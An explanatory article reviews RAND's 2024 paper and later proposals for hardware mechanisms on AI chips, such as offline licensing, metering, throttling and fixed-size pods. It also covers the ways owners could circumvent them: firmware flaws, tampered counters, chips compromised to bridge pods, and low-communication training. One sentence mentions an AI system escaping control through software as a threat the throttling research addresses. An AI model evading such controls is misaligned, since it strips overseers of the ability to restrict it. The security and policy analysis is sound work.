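# Hardware features for governing AI chips: the designs in RAND's 2024 working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues

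## What did the RAND paper examine, and how did it judge feasibility?

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of a chip, or of connected equipment, that enforces a rule about the chip's use or helps outsiders verify that the owner follows it. Most proposed HEMs are for the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. Governments can control chips more easily than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies design and manufacture. The United States already restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. With HEMs, it might be able to allow these sales and instead build limits into the chips on how buyers can use them.

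RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the 81-page working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (WR-A3056-1) on 18 January 2024. Gabriel Kulp is the lead author, and the co-authors are Daniel Gonzales, Lennart Heim, Everett Smith, Prateek Puri, Zev Winkelman and Michael J. D. Vermeer. According to the abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces from RAND's website, the paper explores the export-control objectives these mechanisms could serve, the threats to them, how attackers might compromise them, and possible protections. It develops two designs: offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, and the Fixed Set, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips.

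Gonzales, the second author, is a senior scientist at RAND with a doctorate in theoretical physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His RAND staff profile, *Daniel Gonzales*, lists cybersecurity, electronic warfare and advanced communications among his fields, along with work on the AI chip supply chain and mechanisms for controlling and locating AI chips.

### What export controls leave open

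The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later. In the revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said it was concerned that China would use AI models trained on such chips to improve its weapons and surveillance systems. The controls apply to chips above certain performance thresholds, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, and to computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them, under ECCN 4A090. An exporter needs a licence to send either to a listed destination, and BIS reviews applications for China with a presumption of denial.

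Nearly all of this happens before the chip leaves the seller. Some provisions also cover what happens after the sale by forbidding particular end uses, such as work on supercomputers in China, but they bind exporters largely according to what the exporters know. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs in an order that call for more checking. According to CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*, the government has relied on outreach to exporters and on staff abroad for oversight after the sale. These staff carry out checks before a licence is granted and inspections afterwards.

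According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's (2026) survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, the controls rest on the assumptions that someone can verify who is using a chip after its sale and for what purpose, that someone can detect diversion through third countries, and that restricted buyers cannot get the same computing power by renting it from a cloud provider or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves do not ensure any of this. Diversion is also a practical problem. When the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, released a working paper on the chip supply chain by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, it named shell companies as one means of evasion.

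The controls also burden lawful trade. A performance threshold applies equally to a buyer of ten chips and a buyer of ten thousand, although only the second could train a very large model. Companies and one member of Congress told BIS that the 2022 rule was complex and overly broad, and that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would take the sales American firms lost. BIS rejected part of this criticism but said it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible.

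### The request from BIS

At the end of the October 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comment on seven topics. The second is headed "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090". The RAND paper's subtitle is the same phrase with "ECCNs" spelled out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted ways to keep large numbers of controlled chips from working together to train "large dual-use AI foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. It could then exempt products with such a limit from the two classifications. As an example, BIS described a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their processors and network cards, that could communicate at high speed within the set. Communication with anything outside it would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might identify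 itself to the others by a cryptographic signature, with the secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip. The buyer could still train small and medium-sized models.

BIS asked for specific proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, how long they would take and how much they would cost to bring to market, and whether anyone would buy the resulting products. It also invited other hardware-based ideas for limiting the training of large models. Comments closed on 18 December 2023, a month before RAND published the paper. The Fixed Set is close to BIS's own example, while offline licensing fits the request for other ideas.

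"Hardware" has a fairly loose meaning here. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts network cards and switches as relevant hardware alongside AI chips. It adds that some mechanisms may need no new circuitry, only a change to the firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware. Some hardware-enabled mechanisms only give regulators or auditors better information, while others, including both RAND designs, restrict what the chip can do.

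### Signatures, start-up checks and attestation

Almost every proposed HEM depends on digital signatures. The signer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer computes a signature s from a message m and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check s against m, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Changing a single character of m makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly compute a valid s from the public key alone.

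Either the regulator or the chip can sign a message for the other to check. When the regulator signs a licence, the chip needs only the regulator's public key to check it. An attacker gains nothing by reading that key, but the manufacturer has to ensure that nobody can replace it. When the chip signs a report for the regulator, it must hold its own private key and keep it secret even from the chip's owner.

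Firmware verification, also called secure boot, checks a signature when the chip starts up. A small component that users cannot rewrite, the root of trust, confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware before the chip runs it. Without this check, an owner could install altered firmware that leaves out the restriction. An old version with a known flaw would still pass, because signatures do not expire by themselves, so chips also need rollback protection, which blocks a return to earlier versions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a proposal for a minimal form of offline licensing, describes firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off as relatively common features.

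Attestation lets an outsider learn what state a chip is in. O'Gara and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The chip generates its own pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key in advance.
2. The chip collects measurements of itself, for example which firmware it has loaded.
3. It signs the measurements with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and so learns that the report came from that particular chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

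Ideally, the second step takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the system, including the operating system. NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre GPU that the RAND paper discusses, already has much of this. According to Ansari's summary of the paper, the H100's root of trust relies on keys that NVIDIA fuses into the GPU at manufacture, the H100 verifies signed firmware at start-up, and a TEE in the computer's main processor verifies the GPU's attestation reports.

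If someone corrupts the part of the chip that counts operations, the chip will sign the wrong count with a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat interfering with the measuring parts and forging reports as separate dangers.

### Attackers and protections

NVIDIA designed the H100's security features for cloud computing, where several customers share the same machines and each wants protection from the others. Under export control, the party with a motive to interfere is the chip's owner, who may keep it in a private building for years. The RAND authors recognised this difference and wrote, in a passage Ansari quotes, that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

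An adversary in physical possession of the chip is the hardest case for a HEM. Ansari (not RAND) divides such adversaries into three levels according to their means. Commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or licence-checking logic, which properly enforced signing and start-up checks can in principle deal with. Well-resourced groups outside government could also physically tamper with some chips. States could do so with specialised laboratories, but working on thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for them. Ansari considers a supply-chain compromise the more serious danger from a state, since a weakness inserted during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run.

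A determined owner may also evade the rule without tampering with the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention disguising AI workloads as something else or dividing them among several data centres. Better locks on the chip would not help here, so the fix has to come from how the rule defines and measures use.

Designers can protect the chip itself from interference by strengthening the root of trust and the start-up check, adding sensors that detect tampering, or making the package tamper-evident, so that physical interference leaves traces an inspector can find. According to Ansari, the protections are meant to make circumvention incrementally more costly rather than to prevent it altogether. Any judgment of feasibility therefore depends on how much circumvention would cost and how much the attacker stands to gain.

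### The paper's judgement

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues concluded that HEMs have the potential to help achieve US goals for governing AI, and they pointed to a commercial chip with several of the necessary parts. They were much more cautious about security, writing, as quoted by Ansari, that "more research is needed" to ensure that HEMs stay secure "even when in the physical possession of an adversary".

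This reservation matters considerably for the question BIS had asked. The agency wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent because it was considering an exemption that would let otherwise restricted chips go to China solely because they had the mechanism. If an attacker later found a way around the mechanism, the United States could not recall the chips. Adding the same mechanism to chips that BIS already allows to be exported would be far less risky, because if it failed, the situation would be no worse than it is today.

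O'Gara and colleagues make a similar distinction in the 2025 paper that Kulp co-wrote. They argue that governments might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing existing controls, and would probably want other layers of defence even then. They find it more plausible that HEMs could make governments less likely to extend controls to more countries. CNAS (2024) recommended this weaker kind of bargain to the Commerce Department, which would define a set of security features and exempt exported hardware that has them from new restrictions.

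Later work has not removed this reservation. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), mechanisms that enforce a rule, rather than monitor or verify compliance, are still largely policy proposals, not designs an engineer could build. Ansari notes that two of the most developed alternatives to RAND's designs have not been tested against physical attack because nobody has fabricated either. One uses a guard processor in a sealed enclosure, and the other spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip.

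### Rohlf's objection

In April 2024 the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) published a response to the RAND paper and to *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), a report published ten days before the RAND paper. The CNAS report also proposes attestation and licences. A dedicated security module on the chip would check the licences, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew them periodically. Rohlf compares such schemes to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music. He argues that an implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value, because adversaries will have the mechanism, patching it there is difficult, and any flaw will eventually be found.

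Rohlf's test concerns how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum F to discover a method and a further sum c to apply it to each chip. Defeating n chips then costs F/n + c per chip, which approaches c as n grows. In a hypothetical attack, finding a flaw costs $100 million and exploiting it on 100,000 chips costs almost nothing more, so the attacker spends about $1,000 per chip. If each chip also needed $20,000 of laboratory work, the attack would cost $21,000 per chip, or $2.1 billion in total. A flaw in firmware that all the chips share is an example of the first kind, where the extra cost per chip is negligible. Rohlf's example of the second kind is a chip whose key derives from tiny physical variations unique to it, so an attacker would have to extract each key separately.

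The test supports part of the RAND position, because c is likely to stay high for physical attacks, which Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues regarded as an unsolved problem. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* likewise says that physical attacks on its own design might need expensive equipment and be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. Firmware is the weaker point, but it is also what makes HEMs look cheap and quick to introduce. Rohlf accepts that a firmware mechanism would cost less and be easier to change than one in dedicated circuits, but expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for faults. A design that looks feasible because it reuses what the H100 already contains may therefore fail the test.

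The test is too lenient in one respect, because it assumes that an attacker has to defeat the mechanism on every chip. That is true for a licence that each chip checks separately. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that compromising a few devices might be enough to defeat a limit on cluster size, in which case a high cost per device would offer much less protection.

Ansari disagrees with the demand for near perfection, arguing that a mechanism needs only to make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and smaller groups, and to ensure that attacks by states leave evidence, as in international nuclear inspections. This is persuasive for a treaty that lets inspectors visit and examine the chips. But BIS's exemption did not provide for such inspections, and traces of tampering inside a Chinese data centre that no inspector enters would deter nobody. Rohlf's stricter standard is therefore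 more appropriate for the RAND authors' purpose.

Rohlf also objects that HEMs give no protection unless every GPU powerful enough to fall under the export controls has one, because an adversary will obtain chips without them. This is a strong objection to replacing the controls with HEMs, but a weaker one to exempting chips that have a HEM, because BIS would still restrict chips that lack one. Buyers who can smuggle those chips today could still do so, and the exemption would add to the danger only to the extent that buyers could unlock chips they had bought legally.

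## How would a chip that needs a licence work?

Under offline licensing, the chip checks whether it holds a valid licence. The licence is a small digital file, unrelated to the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no network connection, and its owner can bring the file to it by any route. O'Gara and colleagues report that Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues divided the scheme into the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that cuts performance.

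### Issuing and using up a licence

The RAND paper gave a broad overview of the options. Later in 2024 James Petrie worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, simple enough for a chipmaker to deliver as a firmware update. It works as follows:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID, a unique number that is very difficult to change. For a chip without a connection, an email would do.
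2. The regulator writes a licence containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of use, and signs it with a private key.
3. When the chip starts up, or has used its last allowance, it looks for a new licence. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also confirms that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and that the allowance is a plausible figure.
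4. The chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 3.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. NVIDIA's older A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about eight days on that chip.

The device ID keeps an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the rising licence number prevents reuse on the same chip. But the number works only if the owner can't rewrite the memory that holds it. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use a licence, and restore the copy. Signing the record would not help, because the restored copy would still have a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests eFuses, which a chip can blow but never repair. An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds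 to spare. If a chip had 100 fuses, used one per licence, and worked for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a regulator that wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

Another method needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, called a nonce, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. Old licences can't be reused, but the owner has to contact the regulator at every start-up. This also makes it harder to save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To limit this under the numbered scheme, the regulator could ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before granting more.

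### What the meter could count

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues proposed several quantities that a meter could track. The table follows O'Gara and colleagues' adaptation of that list.

| Quantity | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models |
| Uses of the integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
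| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results and batches of data |
| Data sent over direct links between chips, such as NVIDIA's NVLink | Training or running a model on several chips |
| Data sent over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer | Saving a model during training, distributed training, batches of data |
| Energy in joules | How heavily the hardware is in use |
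| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use |

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues also named elapsed time, the time the chip is switched on, and the number of multiply-accumulate operations, the small steps that make up a matrix multiplication.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. A chip with several clocks could also compare them to detect tampering. However, clock cycles don't distinguish an hour of weather simulation from an hour of AI training. That is acceptable if the regulator only wants to switch chips on or off. Licensing particular kinds of work would require the more specific quantities, and would give owners a reason to disguise one kind of work as another.

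### The 1% fallback and Intel On Demand

In the RAND design, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its computing performance, according to Ansari. Petrie's firmware version blocks all computation without one.

If the licences on 10,000 chips all ran out and each chip kept 1% of its raw computing power, together they would have the power of 100 licensed chips. To match 10,000 licensed chips, the owner would need a million unlicensed ones. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what developers use to train the most advanced models, so the remaining 1% would be of little use for that purpose unless an owner had an enormous stock of chips. But if the throttle slowed only the arithmetic, the owner would still have the full memory of all 10,000 chips, and work limited mainly by memory access would lose much less than 99% of its speed.

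Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. Intel's documentation describes an attestation service for the product that covers a "state certificate" and a "meter certificate". Intel has therefore already combined licences, metering and attestation in one product.

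Intel's lock is good evidence that chipmakers can build and sell such a scheme, but much weaker evidence that the scheme would be secure. A state that defeated an export-control lock could gain the full use of thousands of restricted chips, so it would spend far more on the attempt than a customer trying to get some Intel functions without paying for them.

### What NVIDIA would have to add

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Ansari reports from the RAND paper that NVIDIA could adapt these counters by adding logic that sets maximum values according to a licence. NVIDIA would also have to add:

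- a licence checker, with the regulator's public key in a place that the owner cannot alter;
- secure memory for the numbers of used licences, or a random number generator for nonces;
- a throttle that responds to the meter and that the owner cannot switch off.

Some of this may need little new hardware. The H100 already has rollback protection, according to NVIDIA documentation that Petrie quotes, so it must have secure permanent memory. The documentation does not make clear how much of that memory is unused.

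The counters are harder to secure. Engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly and have no reason to falsify the readings, but a hostile owner does. Ansari points out that the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were not designed to resist tampering, and therefore considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against an adversary. An owner who found a flaw in the firmware might be able to reset or stop a counter, or change the reading before the licence checker receives it. Secure boot would not prevent this if the flaw were in firmware that NVIDIA had signed.

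An owner could also interfere with the wires that carry the signal to the meter. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues suggested taking several readings and checking that they agree. For example, a chip that drew full power for a day while its meter recorded almost no operations would fail the check. Petrie adds that a failed check must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance, since otherwise the owner could keep trying. Even an accurate meter is no use if the owner can run work that is never compared with the allowance, or can disable the throttle.

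Ansari proposes using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure for international agreements. This processor would be easier to protect than counters spread over the chip, but it would have to handle everything that enters or leaves the chip. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

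CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives a similar assessment of the work involved. According to the report, chipmakers should be able to close most of the gaps with moderate effort by extending functions their chips already have. The main technical difficulty it identifies is making the hardware tamper-evident or tamper-proof.

### Spreading the lock across the chip

A chip with only one licence checker gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the chip instead. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Each also controls a minor but essential function, such as an addition or the routing of data to the left or right. When its allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing that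 function and the chip's results become faulty. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

The blocks would take up little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator needs about 70 more gates, so Petrie's limit of 40,000 transistors per block is reasonable. At that limit, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, as Petrie states. They would take up 0.5% of the chip's area only if designers could pack them as densely as the rest of the chip.

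A 128-bit nonce is also long enough to make repeats very unlikely. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, receive two licences per block every day for five years. The regulator would issue about 36 trillion licences. A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches the nonce in any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁵. But the regulator would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, which would require a large service running continuously, whereas the firmware version needs only an occasional email.

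The design considerably improves resistance to physical attack. A laboratory can edit a circuit with a focused ion beam, but most of these tools are too coarse for the smallest features of a modern AI chip, and an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip. The blocks also hold no secret for an attacker to extract. Ansari sees a weakness in how the blocks lie exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

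Repetition does not protect against a design mistake, however. If all 10,000 blocks are copies of one circuit and that circuit accepts a forged licence, all of them will accept it. This is the cheap, general attack that Rohlf warned about. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none, so that one flaw would not defeat them all. This would make the design more robust, but engineers would have more circuits to verify before production, when errors can still be fixed.

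### Throttling while the chip runs

Petrie's blocks make an unlicensed chip useless, whereas the RAND design only slows it down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by four researchers at Princeton University, examines how to slow a chip by degrees while it runs. They propose four controls in the memory system. Three affect the L2 cache, fast memory that the whole chip shares, by reducing its size, delaying its responses or limiting how often it responds. The fourth limits access to the memory inside each processing core. Each control would need at most about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

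The researchers tested the controls in a simulation of an A100 running parts of language models. With an eighth of the cache available, the chip lost 80% of its speed in reading a prompt but only 3% in writing the answer. Delaying the cache's responses eightfold had the opposite effect, with losses of 3% and 80%. A regulator that wanted to slow both kinds of work would therefore need more than one control. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, which at the A100's speed is less than 60 microseconds. (The paper's own figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be a slip.)

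These controls could throttle unlicensed chips, but they would not yet achieve what the RAND paper proposes. After an 80% cut, 10,000 unlicensed chips would still have the computing power of 2,000 licensed ones, compared with 100 under the 1% fallback. The simulations also covered running models, while BIS was mainly worried about training them. The researchers assume that no adversary can alter the hardware on the chip. This is reasonable for their main concern, an AI system that tries to escape control through software, but export controls have to deal with hostile owners, who might do so.

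### How long it would take

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another four years before enough of the world's chips have the mechanism. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a programme that began when CNAS published its report would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032. The second stage is long because new chips only gradually replace those already in use.

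Petrie's firmware version was meant to avoid this delay. In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and thought it could be deployed within a year, including on chips that customers already owned. These customers would have to install the update, so Petrie suggested making installation a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty.

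Two years later, Ansari's ratings were more cautious. The scale has four levels: "currently deployable", "near-term" (requiring engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" and "speculative". On-chip metering is rated "requires R&D" because no working prototype exists. Licensing is "near-term" if it builds on the security features that cloud companies already use, but "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chip. Hardware off-switches are also rated "requires R&D", partly because new chips take years to design and manufacture. The split rating for licensing largely explains the gap between the two forecasts, because Petrie was estimating the time to a working lock, while Ansari was also considering who could break it.

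### Who signs, and who can refuse

Whoever holds the private key decides which chips work. Petrie argues against giving this role to manufacturers, which would have a conflict of interest because refusing a licence could bring them bad publicity. Petrie would, however, let them distribute licences that a regulator approves. This separation is incomplete in the firmware version, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware that the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, could replace the regulator's key with another.

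Petrie's 2025 design fixes the regulator's public key permanently in the chip's circuits, so even the regulator could not replace it if someone stole the matching private key. The thief could then issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, all the chips that depended on it would stop working for good. Petrie's precautions include separate keys for different batches of chips, backups in several countries or regions, and a quorum, in which several independent parties have to sign each licence.

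A quorum protects well against theft, but its effect on the power to disable chips depends on how many signatures it requires. If k of n governments must sign, a thief needs k keys, and n − k + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With two signatures out of three, a thief needs two keys and two governments must refuse. Requiring all three makes theft harder still, but lets any one government disable every chip. Ansari mentions proposals for approval by all or a majority of a group of governments as a way to reduce any single party's control. A majority rule would do this, but a unanimity rule would give each government more control, because under a licensing scheme a chip stops by default.

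Ansari regards this power as the main objection to remote disabling, and rates the idea "speculative" on political grounds, one step below its technical rating. Many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off. CNAS replies that such mechanisms need no secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". This is a fair answer to the fear of spying, since a licence can work without revealing what the chip computes, but a buyer may still worry that the licences will stop in a diplomatic crisis. Longer licences would give buyers more security but would also give a smuggler more time to use a stolen chip.

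How much this matters depends on what else the buyer could get. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an H100 might well prefer one that needs a licence to none at all. This is the case BIS had in mind. A company in a country that already receives unrestricted chips would only lose by the change, and would have a reason to look for another supplier. Chinese buyers may also eventually have alternatives. Rohlf noted in 2024 that China had signalled plans to start about 18 semiconductor projects that year, although chips of comparable performance might be several years away.

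## How could chips be kept from forming large clusters?

The RAND paper's Fixed Set design restricts fast connections between chips to small preauthorised groups, called pods, whereas a licence applies to each chip separately. The limit would hardly affect a university with one pod, but if a company tried to train a very large model on a hundred pods, the slow connections between pods would leave its chips idle most of the time.

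### Why training needs fast links

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. To finish in a reasonable time, developers divide the work among many chips. In data parallelism, a standard method, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different data. Each group calculates a proposed change to every parameter, called a gradient, and the groups average their gradients before starting the next step. Because every parameter has a gradient, each group sends and receives roughly as much data at every step as the whole model contains.

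Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Meta did most of the training in groups of 128 H100s, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each group had to send and receive about 810 GB per step, or 131 GB a second in each direction. By a deliberately high estimate, running the finished model on the same 128 chips would require 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less, because only text goes in and out. A limit between the two figures could keep the groups from training together while still letting each one answer users' questions.

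For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Moving it takes about 0.3 seconds at 450 GB/s, and 140 seconds at 1 GB/s, the limit in BIS's example. If each training step also needs six seconds of computing and the chips wait for every transfer, a step lasts 146 seconds instead of 6.3, and a two-month training run would take almost four years.

### How a pod would work

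O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which chips come assembled as a pod, and each is authorised to connect only with the others in it. A hardware root of trust protects these connections. The chips also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any. They could use signatures to recognise one another, as BIS suggested. For example, each chip could store its partners' public keys and send any device that connects to it a random number to sign. A device that failed this test would get only the slow connection.

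Inside the pod, data would move at the hardware's full speed. The 256-chip pod size and the 1 GB/s outside limit come from BIS's request. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues, who include the RAND paper's lead author, still listed both as open questions. The outside limit, whatever its value, has to apply to the pod as a whole. If each of the 256 chips could send 1 GB/s, they could split the 140 GB of gradients among themselves and send it all out of the pod in about half a second.

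Nobody has solved the problem of replacing broken chips in a Fixed Set. A Google team, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), assumed one interruption per chip per year when it simulated large clusters. At that rate, a 256-chip pod would have an interruption about every day and a half. Not every interruption means a broken chip, but the pod would gradually shrink if broken chips couldn't be replaced. If the manufacturer could add members with a signed message, anyone who stole the signing key could add thousands. Spare chips inside the pod would avoid this risk. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest spares for sealed enclosures that nobody may open for repairs. In a Fixed Set, the spares would have to stay switched off until needed, or the pod would exceed its permitted size.

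The few compromised devices that O'Gara and colleagues warn about could link pods, because only the averaged gradients have to pass between them. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips in pods of 256 and needs one unlocked chip in each pod. The owner would then have to break into only 40 chips. At $20,000 of laboratory work per chip, that would cost $800,000, compared with $200 million for all 10,000.

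### What NVIDIA has and what is missing

NVIDIA already makes the fast links that the design needs within a pod. NVLink, its direct link between chips, carries 900 GB/s on an H100, or 450 GB/s in each direction. Ansari points out that there is no enforced limit on communication outside the pod.

Slowing NVLink alone would not keep chips from forming large clusters. NVLink connects chips that are close together, while data for the rest of the data centre leaves through the PCIe connection and a network card. An owner could also use PCIe to pass data through the computer's main processor to other AI chips, with some loss of performance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delays to PCIe to discourage this, but training data and saved models travel the same way, so the delays would also affect lawful users.

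NVIDIA would also have to decide which component counts the chips. Its cluster management software can already show the layout of the whole cluster, but an owner might easily tamper with it. Network cards and switches are harder to alter but can detect only the devices directly connected to them. Data centres also use different layouts and mix equipment from several suppliers.

According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS's 2022 rule relied too heavily on the speed of connections between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose connection speed buyers could change after the sale. A Fixed Set would therefore need a limit that the owner could not raise by changing settings.

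### Encrypted links between approved chips

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible design that lets a regulator adjust how many chips may connect. Each chip checks another's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and connects with no more than the permitted number. Chips could enforce the cap by encrypting everything they send. A chip without the right key could receive the data but not use it, so whoever controls the keys could limit the size of the cluster.

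Petrie and Aarne work out the details for FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the design with a guard processor in a sealed enclosure. In the version they consider promising for this purpose, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component that the guard processor controls. A cluster would form as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using their unique IDs.
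2. Each guard processor reads from this map which devices its own chip will send to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns a certificate and the recipients' public keys, and may set limits on bandwidth or time.
4. The guard processor generates a random session key to encrypt its chip's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
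6. The recipients' guard processors recover the session key, check the approval if required, and use the key to decrypt the data that follows.

In another version, the guard processor reads the public keys from a table stored on the device. This also protects the data, but does not by itself give a regulator control over the cluster.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. They assume about 75 operations for each of 900 billion bytes a second, on a chip capable of nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second. Dedicated circuits could encrypt the traffic faster. The H100 has them for PCIe but would need more for NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues think later chips may include these circuits anyway, because protecting a model from theft while it runs on several GPUs requires the same encryption. By April 2025 NVIDIA had suggested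 that this might be possible on Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

With encrypted links, an operator can easily replace a broken chip by declaring a new map. But an attacker might raise the cap through the channel the regulator uses to adjust it, and a buyer who needs foreign approval for each new cluster has the same reason to worry about a diplomatic crisis as one who needs licences. Encryption also does not fully remove the bridge problem. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who compromised one recipient could read the sender's data and forge the sender's messages.

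Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the guard processor to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the total time is close to the CNAS estimate for licensing. Replacing the network card with a secure version would be quicker and could work with existing chips.

Scher and Thiergart would leave the chips unchanged. They propose network equipment with a physical switch between high and low speed, which inspectors could check in person or through security cameras. They think this is feasible in under two years. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training. The scheme would work only under an agreement that allows inspections.

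### Training with less communication

All these designs assume that groups of chips have to exchange large amounts of data at nearly every step. Newer training methods have weakened that assumption. In one called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for H steps before communicating. The groups then average the changes they have made:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here M is the number of groups, θ_old is the set of parameters they all started with, and θ_m is the set that group m has reached. Every group updates θ_old, treating Δ as an ordinary gradient, and then begins the next H steps. With H = 100, the groups send 100 times less data than if they did this after every step. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in portions while the chips keep computing.

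This largely defeats a limit of 1 GB/s. In the illustration with 70 billion parameters, 100 steps take 600 seconds of computing. Sending 140 GB and then receiving the average takes 280 seconds, which can happen while the chips keep computing. The limit would therefore add almost no time, whereas it made ordinary training 23 times slower.

Recent results show that such methods work on models of about this size. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with participants who could join and leave freely. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. The largest comparable model in the 2025 research that Ansari cites had 10 billion parameters.

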